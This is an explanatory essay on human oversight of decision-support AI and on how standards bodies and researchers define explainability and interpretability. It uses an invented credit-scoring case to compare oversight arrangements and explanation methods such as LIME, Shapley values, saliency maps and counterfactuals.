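# Explainability and Interpretability in Human Oversight of AI Systems, and How Standards Treat Them

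## What is human oversight of an AI system, and where do explanations come in?

Human oversight of an AI system means that people watch what the system does and can disregard its results, correct them or stop it. Legislators and standards bodies rely on it for systems that affect people's health, income or rights, such as software that reads medical scans or ranks job applicants. They often also ask that the people overseeing the system be able to understand why it produced a given result, since someone who cannot make sense of a result will have trouble judging whether it is wrong. But understanding a result does not by itself enable a person to intervene, and how much it helps depends on what intervening involves.

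*Article 3* of the EU's AI Act, the 2024 law that regulates AI by level of risk, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The model is the part that infers, typically a mathematical function fitted to past data. The system also includes the parts around the model, such as the data feeds, the screen and the rule that turns the model's number into a yes or a no. The provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, and the overseer is the person the deployer assigns to watch it and intervene.

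An invented credit-scoring system makes these roles concrete. A software company, the provider, sells it to a bank, the deployer. The model takes in an applicant's income, debts, years in work and repayment record and puts out a score from 0 to 100, and the system turns any score below 60 into a refusal. A bank officer, the overseer, can override refusals. One of them concerns a self-employed translator with a score of 54, whose clients pay her in a few large sums a year. An explanation, in this setting, is information for the officer about why the system produced that output or how it works. (The related words explainability and interpretability have competing definitions.)

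### Approving, watching and reviewing afterwards

An officer who "can override refusals" might work under different arrangements. The bank may hold each refusal until the officer signs it, send it automatically at the end of the day unless the officer stops it, or send it at once and have the officer read a batch of last month's files. People in the field call the first a human in the loop and the second a human on the loop. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a human over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance.

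*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) uses a causal test to distinguish a person in the loop from a person on the loop. A person is in the loop if the process yields no effective decision without their contribution. A person is on the loop if the process runs to its end by default, but they can prevent, change or override the result. By this test the signed refusals and the end-of-day refusals differ in kind, even if the officer spends a minute on each file in both cases, because when the officer is absent the first bank sends no refusals and the second sends all of them.

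Baum and Laux treat reviewing afterwards as a delayed form of the switch. It differs from live oversight in that the reviewer can no longer step in before the output takes effect, regardless of how much time has passed. A bank that holds its refusals for a week and releases them after a batch review has slow live oversight, while a bank that sends the letters instantly and checks them the same evening is reviewing afterwards. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes a working case, in which tutors read the records of students' chats with an AI system and give feedback on its answers. The students have already received those answers, so any correction benefits later conversations.

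*TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing on human oversight by the EU institutions' data protection authority, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes two weaknesses of checking only a sample. The harm may already have happened, and people outside the sample may suffer errors that nobody sees. If the batch leaves out the translator's file, the review does nothing for her. Yet only a review of many files can show that the system refuses self-employed people far more often than employees with the same earnings. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls for several layers of oversight: someone who corrects single outputs, someone who watches behaviour over many cases and can have the model retrained, and someone who enforces legal and contractual duties.

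Signing every refusal is the slowest safeguard, though it may sound like the strongest, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes how it decays into rubber-stamping as volume grows. Baum and Laux argue that someone who clicks "approve" on each case without exercising judgement is not an overseer at all, because oversight requires a person whom the organisation has prepared, and put in a position, to monitor the process and intervene in it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), by contrast, counts human-in-the-loop work as a common form of oversight. The disagreement is partly about words, but it matters in practice because a count of signatures is weak evidence either way. The EDPS cites an external audit of Viogén, a Spanish tool that rates the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. Officers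 who rubber-stamped nearly everything would produce that figure, and so would careful officers working with a tool that is right 95% of the time. An agreement rate can't distinguish between them because it doesn't show what officers did in the cases the tool got wrong.

The officer who must sign each refusal also has two jobs, making lending decisions and checking the machine that helps make them. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar conflict of roles for a hiring manager who must pick the best candidates and also guard against unfairness. If a bank has nobody else to put in the role, Baum and Laux suggest adding a separate, more senior person who looks at patterns, and designing the system to show when the officer's judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

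### The steps of an intervention

Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a loop in which a person monitors, assesses risk, decides and intervenes. Dividing the loop into smaller steps shows where an explanation could matter. The officer has to notice that a refusal may be wrong, work out whether it is, decide what to do, and act, and then the action has to take effect. A failure at any step leaves the translator without her loan.

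Gaube and colleagues treat noticing as a problem of detecting signals, in which the relevant cue must reach the overseer in time and the overseer must pick it out and read it correctly. Suppose the screen lists the factors that most lowered the score of 54, with "three months without income" at the top. For a translator with irregular payments, that could be the cue, but it works only if the officer reads the list, on a day with perhaps two hundred other lists, nearly all of them unremarkable. The EDPS is sceptical that explanations help here, because explanation tools typically clarify routine decisions and may leave a model's limits hidden in the unusual cases where oversight matters most. A plain flag for applicants unlike those in the model's training data might help more at this step than any explanation of the score.

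An explanation is most useful when the officer is working out whether the refusal is a mistake. Here it only helps the officer decide which document to ask for. The translator's bank statements, which show a large payment in the fourth month, settle the matter. Even a perfectly accurate account of how the model arrived at 54 would not establish whether the translator would repay. The EDPS notes that people who oversee credit scoring often have no natural baseline for judging a decision independently, and a bank rarely learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. All of this also assumes that the explanation matches what the model did, which nobody can take for granted.

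The officer's decision depends mostly on the rules and on weighing a possible bad loan against a possible wrongful refusal. The officer may override the refusal, ask for papers or pass the file to a senior colleague. The list of factors can give the officer something to enter under "reason for override". This matters because Sterz and colleagues suspect that overseers who must file a report after each override may hold back from overriding when they think they lack a good justification. But the list can just as easily give the officer a respectable reason to let the refusal stand.

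The explanation no longer helps once the officer acts. The officer needs a working control, permission and time, and the bank's lending software then has to accept the change and hold back the letter. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to make a difference, such as a broken stop button. They also describe an overseer who sees that a factory robot is about to injure a worker and presses the stop button by reflex. That overseer has to see the danger and know where the button is, but investigators can work out later why the robot moved as it did.

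Poland's public employment service had problems with oversight at nearly every step. Between 2014 and 2019, according to the EDPS, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they received. Advisers had formal authority to change the category, but they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on overriding, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. The system also presented its results in a way that made it hard to judge whether a category suited the person. A better explanation might have eased that last problem, but it would not have helped advisers whose managers forbade overrides.

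### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues take the aim of oversight to be reducing risk, and propose that an overseer is effective if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power is the ability to make a sufficient causal difference to the relevant part of the world, here the loan decision. Epistemic access means having "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation", which covers what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each available action would bring about. Self-control means being able to choose any of the available actions and carry it through, which a sleepless or very bored person may be unable to do. Fitting intentions are those that suit the role, so the overseer has to want to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other interests.

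On this account, the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, and effectiveness is responsibility plus fitting intentions. A deployer such as a bank therefore cannot fairly blame its officer for a wrongful refusal that the officer had no power to change or no means of recognising.

Explanations are one of many factors that affect epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues list sixteen factors that help or hinder oversight and mark which of the four conditions each one usually affects. Fourteen affect epistemic access, including training, expertise in the subject, exhaustion and time pressure. They link making the system understandable to that condition alone, and training is the only factor they link to all four. They base the mapping on argument and earlier research and concede that parts of it need considerable empirical work, so it doesn't show how large any of these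 effects is.

Intentions are probably the condition that explanations can do least about. The EDPS describes experiments on recruitment and lending that the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, ran with 1,400 professionals. The researchers used two AI systems, only one of which they had designed to reduce bias. They found no tendency to follow the fair recommendations over the unfair ones, and participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A loan officer with the same priorities might understand that a refusal was biased and still let it stand.

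The EDPS adopts the four conditions but recasts self-control as "agency", the operator's ability to override the system when appropriate. The change is significant because Sterz and colleagues were concerned with attention and presence of mind, whereas the EDPS is concerned largely with staff who fear the consequences of an override. These are separate problems, so a bank that solves one may still have the other.

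The terms "sufficient" and "fitting" are vague. Sterz and colleagues defend the vagueness by arguing that different settings call for different amounts of power and knowledge. A factory robot might need a stop button, while for a university admissions tool it may be enough that someone can disregard the output and report the problem. This is a fair defence of a definition, but two assessors could apply the four conditions to the same bank and disagree about whether it passes.

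### What else an overseer can go on

Many systems can give an officer a confidence score, an estimate of how likely the output is to be right, even without explaining the output. Sterz and colleagues mention a refinement, conformal prediction, in which the system returns a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability. If the set holds a single answer, the case goes through automatically, and if it holds several, a person chooses. On certain tasks, decisions were more accurate when people had to choose from within the set. Confidence estimates deserve some suspicion because, as the EDPS points out, automated systems often cannot reliably assess the limits of their own capabilities.

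Known failure cases are another source. The EDPS wants operators' training to include examples of wrong recommendations, and cites research in which direct exposure to failures reduced over-reliance. An officer who had seen ten wrongly refused freelancers would pause at the translator's file even without a list of factors. Logs, the system's running records, might show that the income feed broke down on the day she applied. Independent evidence about the case, such as her bank statements or a phone call to a client, takes the most time to gather, but it is the strongest of these sources because it does not pass through the system, so an error in the model cannot affect it.

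Evidence of this kind helps only if the officer looks for it, and automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, makes that less likely. Sterz and colleagues quote an older definition, in which people use the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Reliable systems make this bias more likely. An officer who has checked three hundred refusals and found nothing wrong has good reason to spend attention elsewhere, even though the next file may be the translator's. The opposite error, overriding correct outputs, also does harm. One remedy is to have the officer form a view of the file before seeing the score. Sterz and colleagues report that making people think for themselves first partly counters overreliance on the machine's answer, though people then accept the system less readily. Experiments on whether explanations weaken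 or strengthen automation bias have had mixed results.

### Laws, standards and voluntary frameworks

The documents that cover oversight and explanation differ in how binding they are. A law binds everyone within its scope, and authorities can punish breaches. Article 14 of the AI Act obliges providers to design high-risk systems, including credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively; artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives the starting date as 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. A standard is a technical document that experts agree on within a standards body. Organisations can usually choose whether to follow it, but a law can attach advantages to doing so. Sterz and colleagues note that standards supporting the AI Act will create only a presumption of compliance, so in a dispute a court must still examine whether the oversight is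 effective. A voluntary framework, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), offers optional guidance. Within a standard, "shall" marks a requirement, which anyone who claims to conform must meet, and "should" marks a recommendation. If a clause says the bank officer "shall" be able to interpret the score, it binds a bank that claims conformity, while the same clause with "should" is advice, and neither wording gives an assessor a way to check whether the officer can interpret the score.

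## Are explainability and interpretability the same thing?

A clause saying that the loan officer "shall" be able to interpret the score still leaves open what interpreting it would involve. Many specialists use "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably. NIST separates them, while ISO and IEC, the international bodies that jointly write AI standards, put nearly everything under "explainability". Machine-learning researchers often separate them too, but draw the line in a different place from NIST, so a system that one group calls interpretable may not meet the other's definition.

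### Mechanism and meaning

NIST's 2023 risk management framework, *AI RMF 1.0*, defines explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation" and interpretability as "the meaning of AI systems' output in the context of their designed functional purposes". In the framework, transparency covers what happened in the system, explainability covers how the system reached a decision, and interpretability covers why it reached that decision and what the decision means to the user. In the translator's case, the system gave her 54 and refused her, which is a matter of transparency. Explainability concerns the calculation behind that result. Interpretability concerns its meaning, which is that the system rates her as more likely to miss payments than the bank will accept.

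The distinction goes back to *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report that NIST published in April 2021. Broniatowski reviewed work in psychology and engineering and concluded that explaining and interpreting are separate mental processes that call for separate requirements. He uses "explanation" to mean a description of how a model produced an output, usually in technical detail and without regard to context. An interpretation relates the output to the system's purpose and the decision-maker's goals. He gives the example of a car's "check engine" light. The explanation is that the car's software detected irregularities in the fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

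Broniatowski relies on fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people store the same information at several levels of precision at once and prefer to make decisions using the least precise version that still makes a useful distinction. For example, a beachgoer who looks at hourly rain probabilities may rely only on "essentially no chance of rain". Broniatowski infers that a system may have to show ordinary users less of its workings to help them decide, so making it more interpretable can reduce its explainability. The psychology gives decent support to the idea that people use detailed and simple versions of the same information differently, but it can't establish which version should be called "explainable" and which "interpretable".

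NIST (2021), a draft taxonomy of AI risk published that October, used both terms and still defined them by what people could understand or do. Explainability meant that people could easily understand the model's operations, and interpretability meant that they could use its output to make a meaningful decision. The 2023 definition of explainability refers to a representation of a mechanism and no longer mentions anyone's understanding, so a system could meet it even if nobody reads the representation. However, NIST adds that descriptions should suit the user's role, knowledge and skill.

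Explanation and interpretation are hard to separate even in Broniatowski's own examples. He imagines an algorithm that recommends rejecting a prospective tenant. The interpretation is that the applicant is a risk because they have no rental history, from which they can also see what to do about it. The explanation starts with an analyst putting the applicant's values into the fitted equation, computing a probability of success and finding it below the threshold. But the analyst may also notice that rental history contributed most to the result, and Broniatowski gives "Your application was rejected because you don't have a rental history" as a causal explanation that a person might offer, so the missing rental history appears in both the interpretation and the explanation.

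Much of the confusion between the two terms comes from the word "why", which can mean "what for" or "because of what". Broniatowski presents a loan system as a stack of levels: the hardware at the bottom, then the computation, the neural network, the credit score and, at the top, the loan recommendation. Moving down the stack answers "how", and moving up answers "why" in the sense of "what for", because the neural network runs to produce a score and the bank wants the score to get a recommendation. An officer who asks why the translator got 54 wants to know which facts lowered the score, and has to move down the stack to find them, which NIST labels "how". NIST then blurs the two senses by suggesting that organisations address risks to interpretability with "a description of why an AI system made a particular prediction".

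Other bodies classify the officer's question differently. *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, treats the "why" of an AI decision as a kind of explanation. *Transparency and Explainability*, teaching material from the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for AI, defines interpretability as the ability to know "how and why" a model performed as it did. This definition combines two questions that NIST separates.

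### The umbrella term at ISO and IEC

ISO/IEC (2022) wrote ISO/IEC 22989 to establish a common vocabulary for AI. *Explainability of artificial intelligence systems*, an article from the French telecoms company Orange, reproduces the standard's definition of explainability as a system's capacity to express the "important factors influencing the AI system results" in terms that people can follow. ITI (2022), a technology industry association, repeats the definition and adds that an explanation should cover why the system made a decision without arguing that the decision was the best one. That qualification matters to an overseer because an explanation of why a system refused something doesn't show that refusing was the best decision.

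In September 2025 the same bodies published TS 6254, a Technical Specification on explainability and interpretability. In its introduction, ISO/IEC (2025) acknowledge "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field, because people discuss the same methods as explainability, interpretability and sometimes transparency. Readers may face legal duties under any of these labels, so the specification uses explainability as an umbrella term. It defines explainability as the property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour".

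This wording differs from the 2022 definition in two ways that affect the bank. It ties explainability to a particular audience, so a system may be explainable to the software company's engineers but not to the officer. A note to the definition also extends explainability methods beyond producing explanations to "the enabling of interpretations", so a model that people can read directly would count even if the system never prints a reason.

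Interpretability is still used under the umbrella term, but in narrower senses. In the review draft of TS 6254 that ISO/IEC (2025) circulated in March, a model has intrinsic interpretability if it "holds its criteria and decision process in an intelligible way". A structure of millions of parameters would not usually qualify, even if people could inspect it freely. The draft also defines an explanation as what someone expresses and an interpretation as what a person understands, whether from an explanation or from looking at the model directly. Neither definition specifically concerns the system's purpose, which is central to NIST's version of this pairing.

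The draft wording also separates a rationale from a justification. A rationale identifies causes that affected how the system reached a decision. A justification gives grounds that would be enough to choose that decision, without assuming anything about what caused the system to choose it. An understandable expression of either counts as an explanation. Suppose the bank's policy allows refusals for irregular income, and the screen displays that ground beside the translator's score, although a wrongly recorded debt lowered the score. The officer has received an explanation under the draft definitions, but it makes the error harder to find.

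### What researchers mean by interpretability

People who build models usually use "interpretability" for a property of the model itself, roughly whether a person can follow it. But in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, the computer scientist Zachary Lipton complained that researchers called their models interpretable without agreeing on what that meant, and he broke the idea into parts. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026) uses three of them. A model is simulatable if a person can follow every step from input to result, and decomposable if each component is easy to explain. Algorithmic transparency is how well people can understand the method that trained the model.

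Suppose the bank's model is a table of points. Every applicant starts with 20. The translator gets 12 for her years in work, 14 for low debts and 20 for a clean repayment record, and loses 12 for three months without income, for a total of 54. The model is simulatable because the officer can do that sum on paper, and decomposable because each row makes sense on its own. But the officer can't learn from the table how the software company arrived at a deduction of 12 rather than 5. A table with four hundred rows would still be decomposable but not simulatable, because nobody could work through it in the time available for one file.

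Computer scientist Cynthia Rudin uses the two words for alternative ways of building a system. In her definitions, quoted by Broniatowski, an interpretable model is "constrained in model form so that it is either useful to someone" or respects what people know about the subject, for example that more debt should never raise a credit score. Explainable machine learning starts with a black box, a model whose workings people cannot follow, and adds a second model "created to explain the first". She argues that when the stakes are high, people should use an interpretable model instead, because the second model only approximates the black box and can mislead. Rudin therefore treats explainability as a poor substitute for interpretability, while *The Need for Standardized Explainability* (2020) treats it as the stricter demand, because meeting it means showing the user how the model's parameters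 and subparts enter into each decision.

Broniatowski doubts that simple models are inherently interpretable, since reading one takes training. He describes a model of pneumonia risk that its designers had kept readable, and which showed asthma lowering a patient's risk. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment worked so well that they did better than other patients. But using the rule to decide who needs treatment could kill someone. The example supports both Rudin, because the model's readable form made the rule visible, and Broniatowski, because it took medical knowledge to see that the rule was wrong.

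Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Despite its name, it belongs to explainability under NIST's definitions because it studies mechanisms. The same source can also be used to define either term. Broniatowski cites Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim for a definition of interpretability, roughly the ability to explain or present something in terms a human can understand, while *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* follows the same work in defining explainability.

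### One refusal under four definitions

Three aids that the officer might be given show where the verdicts differ. The first is a risk note stating that about one in eight past borrowers with a score of 54 missed a payment in their first year, compared with one in twelve at the cut-off of 60. The second is a points table, which is kept in a manual while the screen shows only the total. The third is a list of factors for a different model, a neural network that nobody can follow directly. A separate program estimates which inputs lowered the score and puts "three months without income" at the top of the list.

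| Definition | Risk note only | Points table in the manual | Neural network with factor list |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Interpretable, not explainable | Explainable; not interpretable until the officer learns what 54 means | Explainable as far as the list reflects the mechanism; interpretable only on one reading of "why" |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Not explainable | Doubtful, since the system itself expresses no factors | Explainable |
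| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Not explainable | Explainable to an officer who can follow the table | Explainable to an officer who can follow the list |
| Rudin | No verdict without knowing the model | Interpretable | Explainable, not interpretable |

The definitions differ most on the risk note. It is nearly a textbook example of interpretability as NIST defines it, but it fails both ISO/IEC definitions because it contains no factors or reasons. Under ISO/IEC's terms it would probably count as transparency, which, according to Orange, covers making appropriate information about the system available.

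People disagree about the factor list for another reason. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) gives almost the same example of an explanation, a credit system that shows how much debt and income contributed to a refusal. But it also says an explanation should have fidelity, meaning that it should precisely describe the mechanisms that produced the result. Rudin objects that a list from a second model may not do this. Whether the list counts as an explanation is then partly a factual question about how well it matches the network.

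The verdicts also depend on the audience. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) argues that a system's opacity varies with audience, purpose and field of application. The officer may follow the points table easily while the translator, who has never seen one, does not. A provider therefore claims very little by calling its product "explainable" without naming an audience.

### What each kind of knowledge lets an officer catch

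Disagreements over the labels matter because an officer can easily have one kind of knowledge without the other.

With only the risk note, the officer knows what 54 means. The translator narrowly misses the bank's limit, with a risk of one in eight against a maximum of one in twelve, so the file may be worth another ten minutes. But the officer cannot see that the score wrongly treats the months between the translator's client payments as months of lost income, unless the translator's bank statements happen to reveal it.

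With only the points table, the officer finds the 12-point deduction at once, sees that it misdescribes an applicant who is paid a few large sums a year, and works out that without it she would have 66 points and pass. But the officer may not know that the score predicts a missed payment in the first year, not a failure to repay the loan. These risks differ for someone with irregular income, and the deduction may be fair as a forecast of late payment. An officer who thinks the score predicts default would override the refusal because of a misunderstanding, when a loan with repayments timed to her income might have been better.

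So knowing the mechanism and knowing the meaning expose different errors. Broniatowski's division of the audience doesn't fit this well. He thinks explanations mainly serve developers, who debug and improve systems, while interpretations are more useful to regulators, policymakers and general users. He notes that users outside computer science will often simply assume that the developers implemented the algorithm correctly and trained it on representative data. Overseers are needed partly because that assumption can fail. The loan officer is trained as a user but shares some of a developer's responsibility for finding errors, so an interpretation alone isn't enough. Broniatowski says his division isn't absolute, and that someone with both kinds of expertise can connect a mechanism to its consequences, but a bank can't count on its loan officers having both. NIST's account fits the officer's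 situation better because it presents the two properties as jointly helpful to those "operating or overseeing" a system. The officer needs to understand only enough of the mechanism to see which facts about the applicant moved the score.

### Two terms or one

Broniatowski argues for two terms on practical grounds. Standards that treat mechanism and meaning separately could set a measure for each, and could separate requirements about technical design from requirements about the system's purpose. If standards used one term for both, a provider could claim to have met the requirement by handing over a technical description that only its own engineers can use, even though the officer would still not know what 54 means.

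The argument for a single term starts with common usage. ITI acknowledges that many people use the words interchangeably and chooses "explainability", as the ISO standard defines it, for the sake of alignment. ISO/IEC have a similar reason in TS 6254, since a company that must comply with a rule about "interpretability" in one country and "explainability" in another needs the same methods for both. However, the definition of explainability is about reasons for behaviour, so using it for both terms can leave out what a score means for the decision unless a transparency requirement covers it.

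There seems to be a stronger case for distinguishing the two ideas than for relying on the words "explainability" and "interpretability" to distinguish them. "Interpretability" currently covers the purpose-related meaning of an output, the readable form of a model and the study of a network's internals, and a clause that requires it without a definition could refer to any of these. The bank could meet such a clause with the risk note in NIST's sense or with the points table in Rudin's, but either one alone would give the officer only half of what the translator's file requires. A drafter who wants both can use either label and require that the officer be able to state what a score of 54 predicts and name the inputs that lowered it.

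## How are explanations of a model's output made, and how far do they match what the model did?

An officer can read a points table, but needs a separate program to estimate which inputs lowered a neural network's score. The common methods can give different explanations for the same applicant. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean how closely an explanation matches what the model did.

### Models people can follow directly

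A short decision tree is as easy to follow as a points table. Suppose the bank's tree asks, in order, whether the applicant missed a payment in the past two years, went more than two months without income, and has debts exceeding half a year's earnings. Any yes ends in a refusal. The translator gets a no and then a yes. The officer can see that the translator's debts played no part, because her path ended before the question about them. The officer is looking at the model itself, so there is no reconstruction that could be unfaithful to it.

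Lenders have long used scorecards and have only recently extended to more complex models (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*). The usual argument for the change is that complex models, such as deep neural networks, often predict better than simple ones. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) gives this common view as the reason people want explanations computed after the fact. Rudin rejected the argument in a 2019 article about high-stakes decisions. She maintained that simple models often do about as well when the data is a table of meaningful facts, like an applicant's income and debts, and someone has prepared it carefully.

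The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Deep networks have their clearest advantage on images and text, where a single pixel or letter means little, while credit scoring is the kind of problem Rudin had in mind. A points table may still be less accurate than this bank's network, but the bank doesn't have to assume so. It can train both models and compare them on past borrowers whose records weren't used to train either one.

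### LIME: imitating the model around one case

If the bank keeps its network, one option is to build a simple model that imitates the network only on inputs similar to the case at hand. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the best-known version, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). LIME feeds inputs to the network and collects the outputs, so it doesn't need access to the network's internals.

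For the translator, a LIME program would first turn her file into a short list of components that can be on or off, such as "three months without income" and "clean repayment record". It would then make thousands of altered copies, each with some components switched off at random, and run the network on every copy. Copies that resemble the real file count for more than copies that differ a lot. Finally, the program fits a weighted sum to the network's scores, using no more than a set number of components, and the weights in that sum are the explanation. In symbols, it looks for the simple model g that minimises

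L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L = Σ πₓ(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]²

Here f is the network, z is an altered copy, and πₓ(z) weights the copy by its closeness to the real file x. Ω(g) penalizes complexity, which keeps the list short. The result is in effect a small points table that mimics the network for applicants much like her but may be inaccurate for others.

LIME can expose faults that test accuracy doesn't reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism and got 94% of held-out posts right. The LIME explanation for one post showed that the classifier relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The example is also relevant to the accuracy dispute, because a complex model's lead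 on test data may come partly from patterns like these, which won't hold up in use.

Ribeiro and colleagues admit two limits. First, if the network's behaviour changes sharply even among near-identical applicants, no weighted sum will fit it well. They suggest measuring the fit on the altered copies and showing the user the result, which a bank could easily put on the officer's screen. Second, the list can only contain components someone chose at the start. For example, no selection of image patches can explain why a model labels sepia-toned photos "retro". Similarly, if the bank's network reacts to the ratio of debt to income, a list of separate facts will represent that badly.

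### Shapley values: dividing the difference from a baseline

Another approach compares the translator with a reference applicant, called a baseline, and divides the difference between their scores among the inputs. Lloyd Shapley proposed the division rule in 1953, in game theory, for sharing a joint gain among players. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee based the widely used SHAP method on this rule in 2017.

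The program starts from the baseline and switches its values to the translator's, one input at a time, recording how far the output moves at each switch. The size of a movement can depend on which inputs have already switched, so the program averages over every possible order. Input i then receives

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the translator's values and all the others have the baseline's. The right-hand bracket is therefore the change that comes from switching i once the inputs in S have switched. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly those inputs come before i. The credits always add up to the difference between the two applicants' outputs, a property that researchers call completeness.

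A small example shows how much an explanation can depend on the baseline. Let f = x₁ × x₂, where x₁ = 1 means "has a gap in income", x₂ = 1 means "has no savings", and the output is a penalty that applies only when both are true. At the point (1, 1), the output is 1.

- **Baseline (0, 0), an applicant with steady income and savings.** Switching on the gap first leaves the penalty at 0, and switching off the savings then raises it to 1. In the opposite order, the gap causes the whole rise. Averaged over the two orders, each input gets 0.5.
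- **Baseline (0, 1), an applicant with steady income but no savings.** Switching on the gap raises the penalty from 0 to 1 in either order. The savings are the same for both applicants, so switching them changes nothing. The gap gets 1 and the lack of savings gets 0.

Both calculations are correct, but an officer who asks whether the lack of savings mattered will find that it counts as much as the gap in one and not at all in the other. The zero is especially easy to misread, because changing an input that gets no credit can still reverse the result. If this applicant had savings, the model would compute 1 × 0 and the penalty would disappear.

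LIME's scores also depend on a choice, in this case how to weight the combinations of inputs. If LIME gives all four on-off combinations of these two inputs equal weight, the best-fitting sum assigns 0.5 to each input. If it ignores the most distant combination, where both inputs are off, the sum assigns 1 to each.

Lenders in the United States already face this choice. They must state their principal reasons for refusing credit, and the official commentary gives two example methods for identifying those reasons, according to Shanklin and colleagues. One compares the applicant with the average of those at or just above the passing score, and the other with the average of all applicants. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed grouping related inputs into factors that a customer would recognise, then using Shapley values measured from an approved reference applicant. In the translator's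 case, using an approved applicant with a monthly salary as the reference would probably put "three months without income" at the top of the list. If the reference were an approved freelancer with the same gaps, that input would have a Shapley value of zero, and the officer would lose the one cue that points to the mistake.

An attribution depends on other choices besides the baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. One disagreement is over how to treat correlated inputs. Giving the translator a baseline applicant's unbroken income while leaving her "self-employed" describes a kind of applicant who may hardly appear in the bank's records, and the network's score for such an applicant may mean little. Another version of the calculation averages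 only over realistic combinations, but it can assign a lot of credit to an input the model ignores because that input is correlated with one the model uses. The two versions agree only when the inputs are statistically independent, which facts about a person's finances rarely are.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a general, computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The check makes an error in the logic unlikely, but it can't show that the assumptions hold for a given bank's model.

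### Saliency maps and the tests they failed

For images, software usually presents attributions as a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that counted most, such as those showing a shadow on a lung scan. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which is how much the model's score would change for a small change in each pixel. GradCAM uses the last of the network's image-processing layers and highlights broader regions. Guided backpropagation traces the score back towards the pixels and discards negative signals along the way.

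Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on the model. In one test they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer starting from the output layer, and compared the new maps with the original. In another they shuffled the labels on the training images, trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a map reflects what a network has learned, it should change substantially in both tests.

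When the researchers scrambled parts of the network, the maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed. Guided backpropagation, alone or combined with GradCAM, gave nearly the same map however much they scrambled. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without any trained model. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline image to the real one. Its positive and negative values soon lost all correlation with the original ones, but a person could still make out the bird in the map. A doctor who trusts a map because it outlines the right organ could be mistaking the outlines in the image for evidence of what the model did.

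*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later showed that the verdict depends on the task. Guided backpropagation passed when each image held several objects and only one determined the label. The weight test remains in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a model designed to show which patches of an image it uses, and found that the maps changed as they should. This is only partly reassuring, because a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

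A more demanding test covers up the pixels that a map ranks highest and measures how quickly the score falls. The tester has to fill the covered area with something, so the baseline problem returns. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, ran this test on more than 15 methods, using one image classifier and over 2,000 photos. The ranking of the methods changed substantially with the filling, which might be a flat value, random noise or the local average. They also proved that this happens even for a model as simple as a weighted sum. Filling with zeros favours one group of methods, and adding noise favours another. A related test starts from a blank image and restores the highlighted pixels. It gave steadier rankings, but 80% of its score came from images quite unlike ordinary photos, so the steadier rankings don't mean much.

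### Counterfactuals: what would have changed the result

A counterfactual explanation gives a change to the inputs that would have reversed the model's result, such as "approved if debt were lower". A loan officer may care more about this than about how much each input contributed to the result. The program finds a counterfactual by altering the applicant's file, running the model on each altered version, and keeping the versions that the model approves, usually favoring small changes.

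Anyone can do the search by hand on the points table. The translator has 54 points and needs 60. Suppose her 12-point deduction is four points for each of three months without income, and an applicant with no debts gets 20 points instead of her 14. She would have passed with only one month without income (62 points) or with no debts (60 points). Both statements are true of the model, but the one about income is much more useful to the officer because only it leads to the error. A program that reports a single counterfactual might well report the one about debts.

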